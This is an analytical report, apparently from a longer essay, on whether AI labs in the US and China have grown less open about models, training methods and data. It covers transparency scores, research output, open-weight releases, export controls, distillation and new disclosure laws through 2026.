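The drop in the overall average from 58 to 41 exaggerates the change. Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same, 55 were new, and Wan and colleagues deliberately made some of the others stricter. They also had to compile reports for six companies that did not submit one, and four of those companies were new to the index. The seven companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54, and the other six averaged 25. A company that writes its own report can reveal things that no outsider could find, so Anthropic might have scored higher in 2025 if it had written one.

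But over a longer period, from 2023 to 2025, the average score of the six companies included in every edition rose from about 36 to 43, because Amazon and the Israeli company AI21 Labs improved so much. The index shows that Meta and OpenAI have probably become more secretive since 2023, but it doesn't show this for AI companies in general.

The best evidence that leading labs have become less open is the specific disclosures that companies stopped making, because these omissions don't depend on how a transparency indicator is worded. In 2024 OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as the provider of its computing power, but in 2025 it didn't name a provider. It had also described in some detail how it caught people breaking its usage rules, but published much less about this for its newer model, o3. Meta published a technical report for Llama 2 but not for Llama 4.

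Labs disclose much more about some subjects than others. Anthropic and OpenAI each earned at most three of the 34 points for data, computing power and other resources. But they were among only four companies that tested their models for risks before release and published the results at the same time. A rival learns less from a safety test than from a training method, so this is roughly what one would expect from labs worried about competitors.

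### Counting papers

Paper counts cover a longer period but are harder to interpret. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 generative AI papers published between January 2020 and March 2025 by five companies and six American universities. They divided credit for each paper among its authors' institutions. Google DeepMind was credited with 969 papers, Microsoft with 369, Meta and OpenAI with 64 each, and Anthropic with 62.

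Strauss and colleagues found "some evidence" of a broad decline between 2023 and 2024, with a particularly steep fall at Google DeepMind. Part of the broad decline may come from gaps in the database, since a decline would be odd in such a fast-growing field. DeepMind's steeper fall is more informative. The lab may have withheld papers for competitive reasons, or its researchers may have had less time to write them because they were working on Gemini, Google's main AI model. Both would be effects of commercial competition, but only the first would be a decision to keep research secret.

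Companies' share of AI papers had begun to fall before ChatGPT. According to *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025), industry-funded papers fell from 11 percent of papers at top AI conferences in 2020 to 9 percent in 2022. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) used language models to classify 56,800 papers from five leading conferences and found that the share with at least one company author peaked between 2018 and 2021. The number of company papers may not have fallen, though, because these conferences published ten times as many papers in 2024 as in 2014.

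Published papers have become more open. Coakley and colleagues found that the share of experimental papers with both open code and open data rose from 11 percent in 2014 to 64 percent in 2024. Since 2018, company papers have documented their experiments more thoroughly than purely academic ones. This is evidence against a general retreat into secrecy, but it covers only work that someone chose to publish. Coakley and colleagues suggest that companies may now publish mainly what no longer gives them an edge. If so, published papers could become more open every year while labs withheld more of their best work.

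The same problem affects counts of safety research. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) found 80 papers on safe AI development from three companies, but warned that the companies might have done more research than they published. Some safety methods also make models more capable, which gives a lab a competitive reason to keep those methods private. Others may go unpublished just because nobody wants to write the paper.

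### Where the four labs stand in 2026

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) concludes that the most capable AI systems are also the least transparent. Frontier labs no longer report their models' parameter counts, which they used to advertise. According to ComplexDiscovery's summary of the report, 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 were released without their training code.

OpenAI has become somewhat more open in other ways. In August 2025 it released the weights of two language models, its first such release since GPT-2, but kept those of its best models private. On 22 November 2026 it published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a record of its pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen (in this case, OpenAI's own code). Outsiders had previously lacked these data, and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, used them to calculate that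 loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025.

OpenAI also had a use for the numbers. On 30 November Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and suggested measuring this with perplexity, which is closely related. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan responded on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which included Anthropic's own figures. He argued that the measure is easy to game and misses much of what makes models capable. Competitors can learn from these figures how quickly each company is improving, but not how to train a better model.

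Anthropic keeps its weights and training methods private but publishes a lot about safety and how people use its models, including an analysis of a million conversations with Claude. In April 2026 it restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it was much better at hacking than earlier models. It gave selected organisations access so that they could secure their software first. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, but found no clear practical gain in finding them. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

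Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said that because of commercial pressure some things "can't be shared quite as openly anymore", which he called a shame but understandable (Albergotti, 2026, *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*). He thinks this loss of openness has slowed the field. Staff at other top labs told Albergotti that it makes little difference, because people change jobs so often that the research might as well be public.

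Meta has moved furthest from its earlier openness. It still released the weights of Llama 4, but by 2025 it disclosed less about its models than Google or Anthropic, which keep the weights of their main models private. In July 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, cited safety concerns and wrote that the company would have to be careful about what it open-sourced as it pursued superintelligence.

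### Did the change follow 2017 or ChatGPT?

China's plan does not seem to have made Western labs more secretive. Such a change should have begun in late 2017 or 2018, but in that period DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, and Google released the code and weights of BERT, then one of the best language models. In March 2022 DeepMind published its Chinchilla paper, which explained how to divide a training budget between a larger model and more data, advice that any competitor could use.

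Google disclosed less about its language model PaLM 2 than about its predecessor, PaLM. The PaLM paper, from April 2022, gave the model's size (540 billion parameters), the amount of training data and the number of chips. In its May 2023 report on PaLM 2, Google withheld the model's size and the details of its architecture. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two publications. The *Washington Post* reported that Jeff Dean, then Google's head of AI, told staff in February 2023 that Google would share papers only after turning the research into products.

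A former DeepMind engineer also placed the change around 2023, telling Nolan that anyone who joined before then "thought they were joining an AI research lab" and was then asked to build products for Google.

Some of the decline in openness began before ChatGPT. OpenAI was already withholding model weights in 2020, and companies' share of conference papers was falling by 2022. The transparency index can't be used to date the decline, because its first edition came out almost a year after ChatGPT. But late 2022 and early 2023 fit much better than 2017 as the time when labs became less open about training methods and model sizes.

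However, the timing alone doesn't rule out a national race. The United States imposed its first broad controls on exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, less than two months before ChatGPT came out. Separating the two causes also requires looking at what labs withheld and the reasons they gave.

### Commercial rivals

Companies often cite competition. When Anthropic withheld information from the transparency index, it usually said that the information was proprietary and that it was protecting "competitive advantages and intellectual property". It gave this answer for 27 of the 100 indicators. Google told Wan and colleagues that figures for computing power and model size could give competitors an idea of its approach. It said the figures might also help "bad actors" reverse-engineer its models, but its main concern was trade secrets.

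DeepMind became less open about its protein research as that research became more commercially valuable, even though the work has little to do with chatbots or a race to build AGI. In 2021 the lab released the code and weights of AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins. In May 2024 it published AlphaFold 3 in *Nature* without the code, partly to protect the drug-discovery business of its sister company, Isomorphic Labs. After scientists protested, it released the code that November and let academics request the weights.

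Competition doesn't always lead to secrecy. IBM scored 95 in the 2025 index, the highest score in the index's history, and even disclosed what its model cost to build. IBM advertises its trustworthiness and sells AI to businesses, which may want to know what data went into a model before they rely on it. It also isn't competing to have the most capable model, so it has less to lose from disclosure. Companies reveal the least about training compute for the models that probably used the most.

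Secrecy should also make hiring harder, because researchers like to publish. Zeki Data, a company that tracks AI staff, found that DeepMind's share of research and engineering hires in Europe, the Middle East and Africa fell from 49 percent in 2022–23 to 18.6 percent in 2025–26. Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, told Nolan that the decline coincided with the tighter publication rules.

But the rules were probably not the main cause. A quarter of the researchers and engineers who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026 went to Anthropic, which is also secretive about its training methods. Current and former staff mentioned cash offers, shares in companies about to go public, and frustration with Google's place in the AI race. If researchers will accept secrecy for enough money, Sutskever's "recruitment purposes" are a weaker reason to publish than they were in 2016.

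### Misuse and lawsuits

Fear of misuse is the best explanation for some decisions about access. OpenAI eventually released GPT-2, as one would expect if it feared misuse rather than losing a lead. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview even though it had commercial reasons to sell the model widely.

Fear of misuse is a poor explanation for much of the rest. It is hard to see how a criminal could use the name of OpenAI's cloud provider or the amount of water a company used in training. Whittlestone and Ovadya warned in 2019 that labs might cite misuse "as an excuse for simply keeping research advances to themselves", and suggested that well-established processes and institutions for deciding what to publish could prevent this.

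In March 2023, Anthropic said that it generally didn't publish research on making models more capable because it did not want to speed up AI progress. By 2025, its standard answer to the transparency index was about competitive advantage. The two reasons are compatible, because a company that withholds research out of a sincere wish not to speed up AI progress also benefits by keeping that research from competitors.

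Legal risk mainly affects disclosure about training data. Wan and colleagues note that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from revealing what they trained their models on. Anthropic settled one such case for $1.5 billion. Companies disclosed less about the properties of their training data than about any other major subject in the 2025 index, earning 15 percent of the available points on average.

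Meta's papers suggest that the risk of lawsuits is more than an excuse. Its paper on the first Llama model, in February 2023, listed the sources of the training data, including a collection that turned out to contain pirated books. Five months later, its paper on Llama 2 said only that the data came from publicly available sources. Meta let anyone download Llama 2's weights, so it was hardly trying to keep the model from competitors, though it may still have thought its mixture of data was worth protecting. Lawsuits don't explain why OpenAI and Google stopped publishing the size of their models.

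### The national race

The labs did not mention China or any other country when explaining these decisions, but this is limited evidence that national rivalry played no part. "Competitors" can include Chinese companies, and a lab that worries about Chinese spies may prefer not to discuss it. Eight of the 13 companies in the 2025 index described how they protect their models from theft, and foreign governments are among the most likely thieves. A national race could also have made a lead more valuable without visibly changing what labs published, since they were already keeping their methods from one another.

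OpenAI's release of open weights in August 2025 is a rare case of a leading American lab publicly linking disclosure to its country's position. By then, DeepSeek and Alibaba had made Chinese models a popular choice for developers who wanted open weights. Altman said OpenAI was excited for the world to build on an open AI stack created in the United States, presenting national rivalry as a reason to give the models away.

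## Do governments in the race push labs to publish or to keep quiet?

China has the best-known national AI plan, yet Chinese labs have become the main publishers of capable open-weight models, so a national race does not necessarily make labs secretive. Governments have pushed labs toward both openness and secrecy. In 2026 Beijing praised open source while restricting where AI researchers could travel, and Washington supported open models while temporarily barring foreigners from some American ones. Most of these measures have not visibly changed what any lab published.

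### What DeepSeek released with R1

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, modify and sell the model. R1 is a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of working before it answers. OpenAI had introduced the first well-known reasoning model, o1, four months earlier, but showed users only a summary of the working and did not explain the training in detail. DeepSeek showed the full working and published a paper on how to train such a model.

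The paper describes two models. DeepSeek made the first, R1-Zero, by training its base model, V3, on maths and programming problems whose answers a computer could check. V3 wrote a group of attempts at each problem, and the training program made those that scored above the group's average more likely in future. This is reinforcement learning, which was also used to train AlphaGo. R1-Zero's training used no human examples of how to reason. The model's score on a 2024 American maths competition rose from 15.6 percent to 71 percent.

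R1-Zero's written reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages. To fix this, DeepSeek began R1's training with a few thousand readable solutions. It then repeated the reinforcement learning, trained the model on about 800,000 more examples and finished with another round of reinforcement learning. It used the same 800,000 examples to improve six smaller models from Alibaba and Meta, and released those too.

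DeepSeek also reported what had failed, which can save a rival months of work. For example, a tree search inspired by AlphaGo did not scale up well, partly because a text can continue in far more ways than a Go game can.

DeepSeek kept its training data and training code private. Within about a week, the AI company Hugging Face started the Open-R1 project to rebuild the missing parts. In September 2025 *Nature* published a longer version of the paper after eight experts had reviewed it. This version described the data more fully and put the cost of turning V3 into R1 at $294,000, on top of roughly $6 million for V3 itself. The journal's reviewers, rather than a government, also got DeepSeek to disclose more about risk by adding safety tests, which the January paper had almost entirely lacked.

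Open weights don't make a lab transparent in other ways. In the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, DeepSeek scored 32 and Alibaba 26, both below OpenAI's 35, although neither Chinese company submitted its own report. Most of the index covers data, computing power and use, and weights reveal little about these.

### Why Chinese labs release their weights

State support doesn't explain the timing of Chinese labs' open releases well. The 2030 plan endorsed open source in 2017, but Alibaba first released weights for its Qwen models in August 2023, and DeepSeek followed that November. Under the same policy, Baidu and the Beijing start-up Moonshot kept their main models closed until 2025. Baidu's chief executive argued in 2024 that open models would fall further behind closed ones. Stronger state endorsements, such as AI Plus, came after DeepSeek's R1.

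The direct rewards are also small. According to American Affairs' *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition*, Hangzhou, home to DeepSeek and Alibaba, pays 1 million yuan (about $140,000) for making a model open source. Products for manufacturing and heavy industry earn five times as much. The open-source reward would cover about half the cost of turning DeepSeek's V3 into R1, and it is negligible for Alibaba. The city's subsidies for computing power are much larger, at 10 billion yuan over four years, but companies can benefit from them without publishing anything.

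The state's permission has probably mattered more than its money. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that Beijing could have stopped the release of DeepSeek V4, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and Moonshot's Kimi K3, and so must have found the risk acceptable. Xi Jinping said in July 2026 that "we must" encourage "open source and openness". Some observers took this as a decision in favour of open weights, but Webster disagrees because Xi also called in the same speech for security, "controllability" and better safeguards against loss of control.

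Scarce chips give Chinese labs another reason to publish. A lab needs chips both to train its next model and to run the current one for customers, and American export controls limit how many it can get. If it releases the weights, customers can run the model on their own chips. Open weights also help labs win foreign users, who may not want to send their data to a server in China. Webster adds that people who build on Qwen might later buy Alibaba's cloud services.

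DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, gave different reasons for publishing in a July 2024 interview with the Chinese business outlet 36Kr. He said that the company lost little by publishing, and that it earned respect and gave engineers the satisfaction of seeing others follow their work. That is close to the recruitment argument Ilya Sutskever made at OpenAI in 2016. Liang also thought that when the technology is changing fast, keeping a model closed protects a company only for a while.

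DeepSeek could also weaken OpenAI by publishing, because anyone could run R1 without paying for o1. In February 2025, less than three weeks after R1 came out, OpenAI began to show users slightly more of its models' reasoning, apparently in response to the Chinese lab's disclosure.

The best evidence on these explanations comes from the companies that changed their minds. Baidu announced in February 2025 that it would open its next main model, and Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K2 in July. Chips had been scarce for more than two years, and Beijing's policy on open source had not changed much by February, but DeepSeek had begun taking users and attention from other Chinese companies. This suggests that the companies were responding to a commercial race, much of it inside China. The national race still contributed through the chip shortage, so American export controls may have done more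 to encourage Chinese companies to release their weights than the Chinese government's rewards did.

### How far Chinese labs closed up in 2026

Alibaba has gone furthest towards closed models. In August 2026 it launched Qwen3.8-Max, then its most powerful model, and said it would publish the weights the following week, according to Zhang's *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models* (2026). That same week, TechNode's *Alibaba Reportedly Plans Revenue-Sharing Terms for Next Qwen Model* (2026) reported that the company planned to take a share of large commercial users' revenue from its next open-weight model. Anyone could still download the model under such terms.

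In November Alibaba kept the weights of its next flagship, Qwen4-Max, private. It had also kept Qwen2.5-Max and Qwen3-Max closed in 2025, so the open release planned for August was the exception among its largest models. Stan (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, nevertheless contrasts the closed release with earlier Qwen flagships. According to EconoTimes' *Alibaba Says Qwen4-Max Outscored Claude and Kimi in Coding Tests* (2026), smaller Qwen4 models would follow soon.

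Alibaba usually sells access to its best model and gives away smaller ones to attract customers. This is a simpler explanation for why it would stop publishing than its progress in catching up with competitors. Catching up may have given it more reason to stop, since it said that Qwen4-Max had beaten Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 in coding tests, but it also kept its largest models closed in 2025, when it was further behind.

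DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai were still releasing the weights of leading models in 2026, so one company's decision about one model is not yet a general retreat from openness. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reported that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was available to download in October.

### China's new controls

The Chinese government has meanwhile tried to stop people and technology from leaving the country. In April 2026 the state planning agency ordered Meta to unwind its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI start-up founded in China. Over the following months the commerce ministry held talks with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). The talks covered open and closed models,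 including some not yet released. Officials also discussed treating leaks of AI technology as national security offences.

The talks did not immediately make Alibaba more secretive, since it announced the open release of Qwen3.8-Max a month after they became public. But the talks show that Beijing was seriously considering restrictions. At a roundtable in May, Chinese legal experts had proposed that developers of basic open-source tools would only need to file a notice, while more advanced technology would go through a security review. Under their proposal, the state would bar the public release of the most sensitive models or restrict them to use within China. *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) reported that policy analysts expected a change as models such as GLM-5.2 approached the frontier.

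Governments can also restrict researchers' travel to try to stop them from sharing unpublished knowledge abroad. InternetUA's *They Fear a Technology Leak* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Bloomberg report, says that leading AI specialists at private Chinese companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek have faced limits on foreign travel since early 2026. In September, Chinese authorities reportedly told some AI and chip executives that their spouses and children also needed permission to go abroad, even for short trips. Bloomberg relied on unnamed sources, and the number of people affected is unknown.

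Public rules point the same way. Since 15 September 2026 the State Council has been able to ban citizens from leaving China if they break technology export rules or endanger "industrial or technological security", according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026). People who commit offences abroad can face bans of six months to three years after they return. Researchers might reasonably become more careful about what they discuss with foreign colleagues, because no one outside the government knows how broadly officials will interpret that phrase. But researchers who can't travel can still put papers online, and no lab is known to have withheld a paper because of these limits.

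In October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce drafted export controls that deal directly with model releases. *Announcement No. 48* (2026) proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's list of banned and restricted exports. The additions include software that uses AI to write and vary malicious code, which companies would be banned from exporting, and AI tools for finding security flaws, which would need an export licence. The public could comment until 15 November, but companies had to start registering relevant exports at once.

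The draft treats forms of disclosure very differently:

| What a Chinese company does | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Leaves technology it has already published online | Exempt |
| Publishes a restricted technology as open source | Needs a licence, which the ministry grants automatically |
| Lets foreigners use a model through a website or app | Not an export |
| Installs a restricted model on a foreign customer's servers | Needs a licence |

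The ministry's spokesperson said companies using the automatic licence could in effect export as soon as they filed, and that the government wanted to encourage open source. According to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), an account linked to the state broadcaster said on 22 October that DeepSeek and the Shanghai lab MiniMax had completed registration for open releases and overseas licensing. The weights of GLM-5.3 were online within days of the announcement. The new system therefore did not stop these companies from publishing.

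It could still matter later, because once every open release of a restricted technology needs a licence, officials can start refusing them without a new law. The most likely reason for refusing would be hacking. Webster thinks the government is less worried that dissidents will use open models, because it already monitors the internet closely and the best models can need millions of dollars of hardware. A model that could attack Chinese networks would be harder to tolerate. But a joint American and British assessment in July 2026 found that recent Chinese models were significantly behind in offensive hacking.

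Alibaba launched the closed Qwen4-Max around the time the comment period ended, so it may have been anticipating stricter rules, but there is no evidence that officials asked it to keep the model closed. Alibaba's plan for revenue sharing dates from before the draft, and wanting to earn more from its best model would be reason enough to keep the weights private.

### What Washington restricted and encouraged

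The United States briefly adopted export controls on model weights. In January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. It required licences to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, a level that only the largest models would reach. The framework exempted published weights.

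The framework could have stopped an American lab from storing its best model in some foreign data centres, but the lab could have escaped this control by publishing the model's weights. The restriction never took practical effect, because on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule.

Two months later, the administration's AI Action Plan argued that open models had "geostrategic value" because they could become global standards in business and research. The government promised to help start-ups and academics get computing power and to encourage small businesses to adopt open models. It let developers decide whether to release their models openly.

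OpenAI released its two open-weight models two weeks after the plan, but Altman had announced in March that one was coming, so the plan can't have prompted the project. Competition from DeepSeek, which both Altman and the government were thinking about by then, is a better explanation. The plan may still have reassured OpenAI that the government would not object.

In June 2026 the administration acted much more forcefully and ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its Fable and Mythos models. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic turned the models off for all users because it couldn't check nationality in real time. The government later lifted the controls on Fable after Anthropic added safeguards, while Mythos remained available only to some trusted American organisations. The order changed who could use the models but not what Anthropic published, because the company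 had not been planning to release the weights.

### Training on a rival's answers

American companies have restricted some information to stop rivals from copying their models through distillation. In distillation, a developer puts many questions to a strong model and trains a weaker one on the answers. DeepSeek's six smaller models show how well this can work, especially when the answers include the full reasoning. A company can legally distil its own model, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' answers to build competing ones.

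Soon after R1's release, OpenAI said it had signs that DeepSeek had distilled its models. DeepSeek replied in *Nature* that it had not deliberately trained on OpenAI's output, but that the web pages used to train V3 contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models. Both accounts could be partly true, and outsiders can't determine what happened without DeepSeek's training data.

In October 2026 Anthropic reported distillation attempts on an industrial scale. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that the company responded by preventing users from editing conversation history, a technique people had used to extract the model's reasoning. Rivalry with Chinese labs therefore changed what an American lab let outsiders see, but Anthropic made the change itself and would have had the same reason to stop an American competitor. By mid-October the federal government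 had neither issued a comprehensive policy on distillation nor put the Chinese labs on its trade blacklist for it.

The defences may also have reduced what Chinese labs publish. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November 2026, but delayed it. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites one person familiar with the matter who said better safeguards against distillation were partly responsible. If Z.ai intends to release the weights, as it did with GLM-5.3, secrecy at American labs has helped delay an open model in China.

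In October, Washington also ordered federal civilian agencies to stop using AI from Chinese companies. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry accused Washington of "overstretching the concept of national security". The order slightly reduces the benefit to Chinese labs of publishing, because it rules out one large group of possible foreign users, but it doesn't prevent them from publishing anything.

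### The chip rule of November 2026

Chinese companies had been bypassing the chip controls by renting advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for large-scale use of such rentals. According to The Business Times, Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months but expects to take a year or more if it loses all foreign computing power. Z.ai's delayed GLM-5.5 could slip to the first quarter of 2027 or later.

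If Moonshot goes from two major models a year to one, it will publish less without becoming more secretive. It will also have fewer chips for serving customers, which gives it more reason to let them run its models themselves. The rule could therefore lead to fewer Chinese models but a larger share with open weights. The rule is too recent to have had either effect, and Z.ai had already missed its schedule partly for other reasons.

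### Laws that require safety disclosure

California and the European Union require AI companies to disclose information about risk. California's governor signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that train a model with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, meaning risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and explain how far outside evaluators were involved.

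The EU's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Every provider must publish a summary of its training data and have a copyright policy. Under the official template for the summary, providers list the top 10 percent of internet domains they took text from, ranked by the amount taken. Providers of the most powerful models must also test for serious risks and report incidents to the European Commission's AI Office.

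| Information | California | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Public | To the AI Office, with a public summary where needed |
| Risk tests on the most powerful models | Public summary | To the AI Office, with a public summary where needed |
| Serious incidents | To state officials | To the AI Office |
| Training data | Public summary, under a separate law | Public summary |
| Model size and design | Not required | To the AI Office on request |
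| Weights | Not required | Not required |

(The EU entries on frameworks and risk tests follow the voluntary code of practice that most large American labs have signed as a way of complying.)

These laws have led labs to publish some new documents, such as the compliance framework for the California law that Anthropic published in December 2025. Much of the content was not new, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had voluntary safety frameworks. The laws may do more to stop companies from skipping disclosures when they are in a hurry. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 weeks before it published a safety report, and xAI released Grok 4 that July without one. Either company would probably break the California law if it did the same today.

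A competitor couldn't learn how to train a better model from any of this. California lets companies remove trade secrets from the documents they publish, provided they describe and justify what they removed. It also requires them to explain how they protect unreleased weights from theft, and the EU requires providers of the most powerful models to protect theirs. A lab can therefore become more open about risk while becoming more secretive about methods, as OpenAI did with the GPT-4 report. DeepSeek did the opposite in January 2025, when it published R1's weights and training method but almost nothing about safety.

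Safety duties can discourage companies from releasing open weights. A company that sells access to a model can monitor misuse and switch the model off after an accident, but it can't recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. The EU partly offsets this by exempting open-source models from most of the paperwork. The exemption doesn't cover models powerful enough to pose what EU law calls systemic risk, which regulators presume when training used more than 10^25 operations.

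DeepSeek's V3 was below both thresholds. Training takes roughly six operations for each active parameter and each token (a word or part of a word). V3 has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the EU threshold and a thirtieth of California's. The reinforcement learning that turned V3 into R1 added little to that total. R1, the most influential open-weight model of 2025, would therefore not have faced the strictest duties in either place.

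Newer Chinese models are larger. Qwen3.8-Max has 95 billion active parameters, according to Zhang. If Alibaba trained it on 36 trillion tokens, as it did the Qwen3 models of 2025, training would have taken about 2 × 10^25 operations, which is twice the EU threshold and a fifth of California's. On that estimate, if Alibaba offered the model in Europe, it would have to test it for serious risks and report to the AI Office, but it would not have to publish anything under the California law.

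The American federal government has so far relied on voluntary commitments. In September 2026 six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Gan describes it as four layers of safety controls and audits, with no penalties and no limit on how fast labs develop their models. Auditors would need information that the labs keep from the public, but an audit doesn't by itself require anyone to publish the results.
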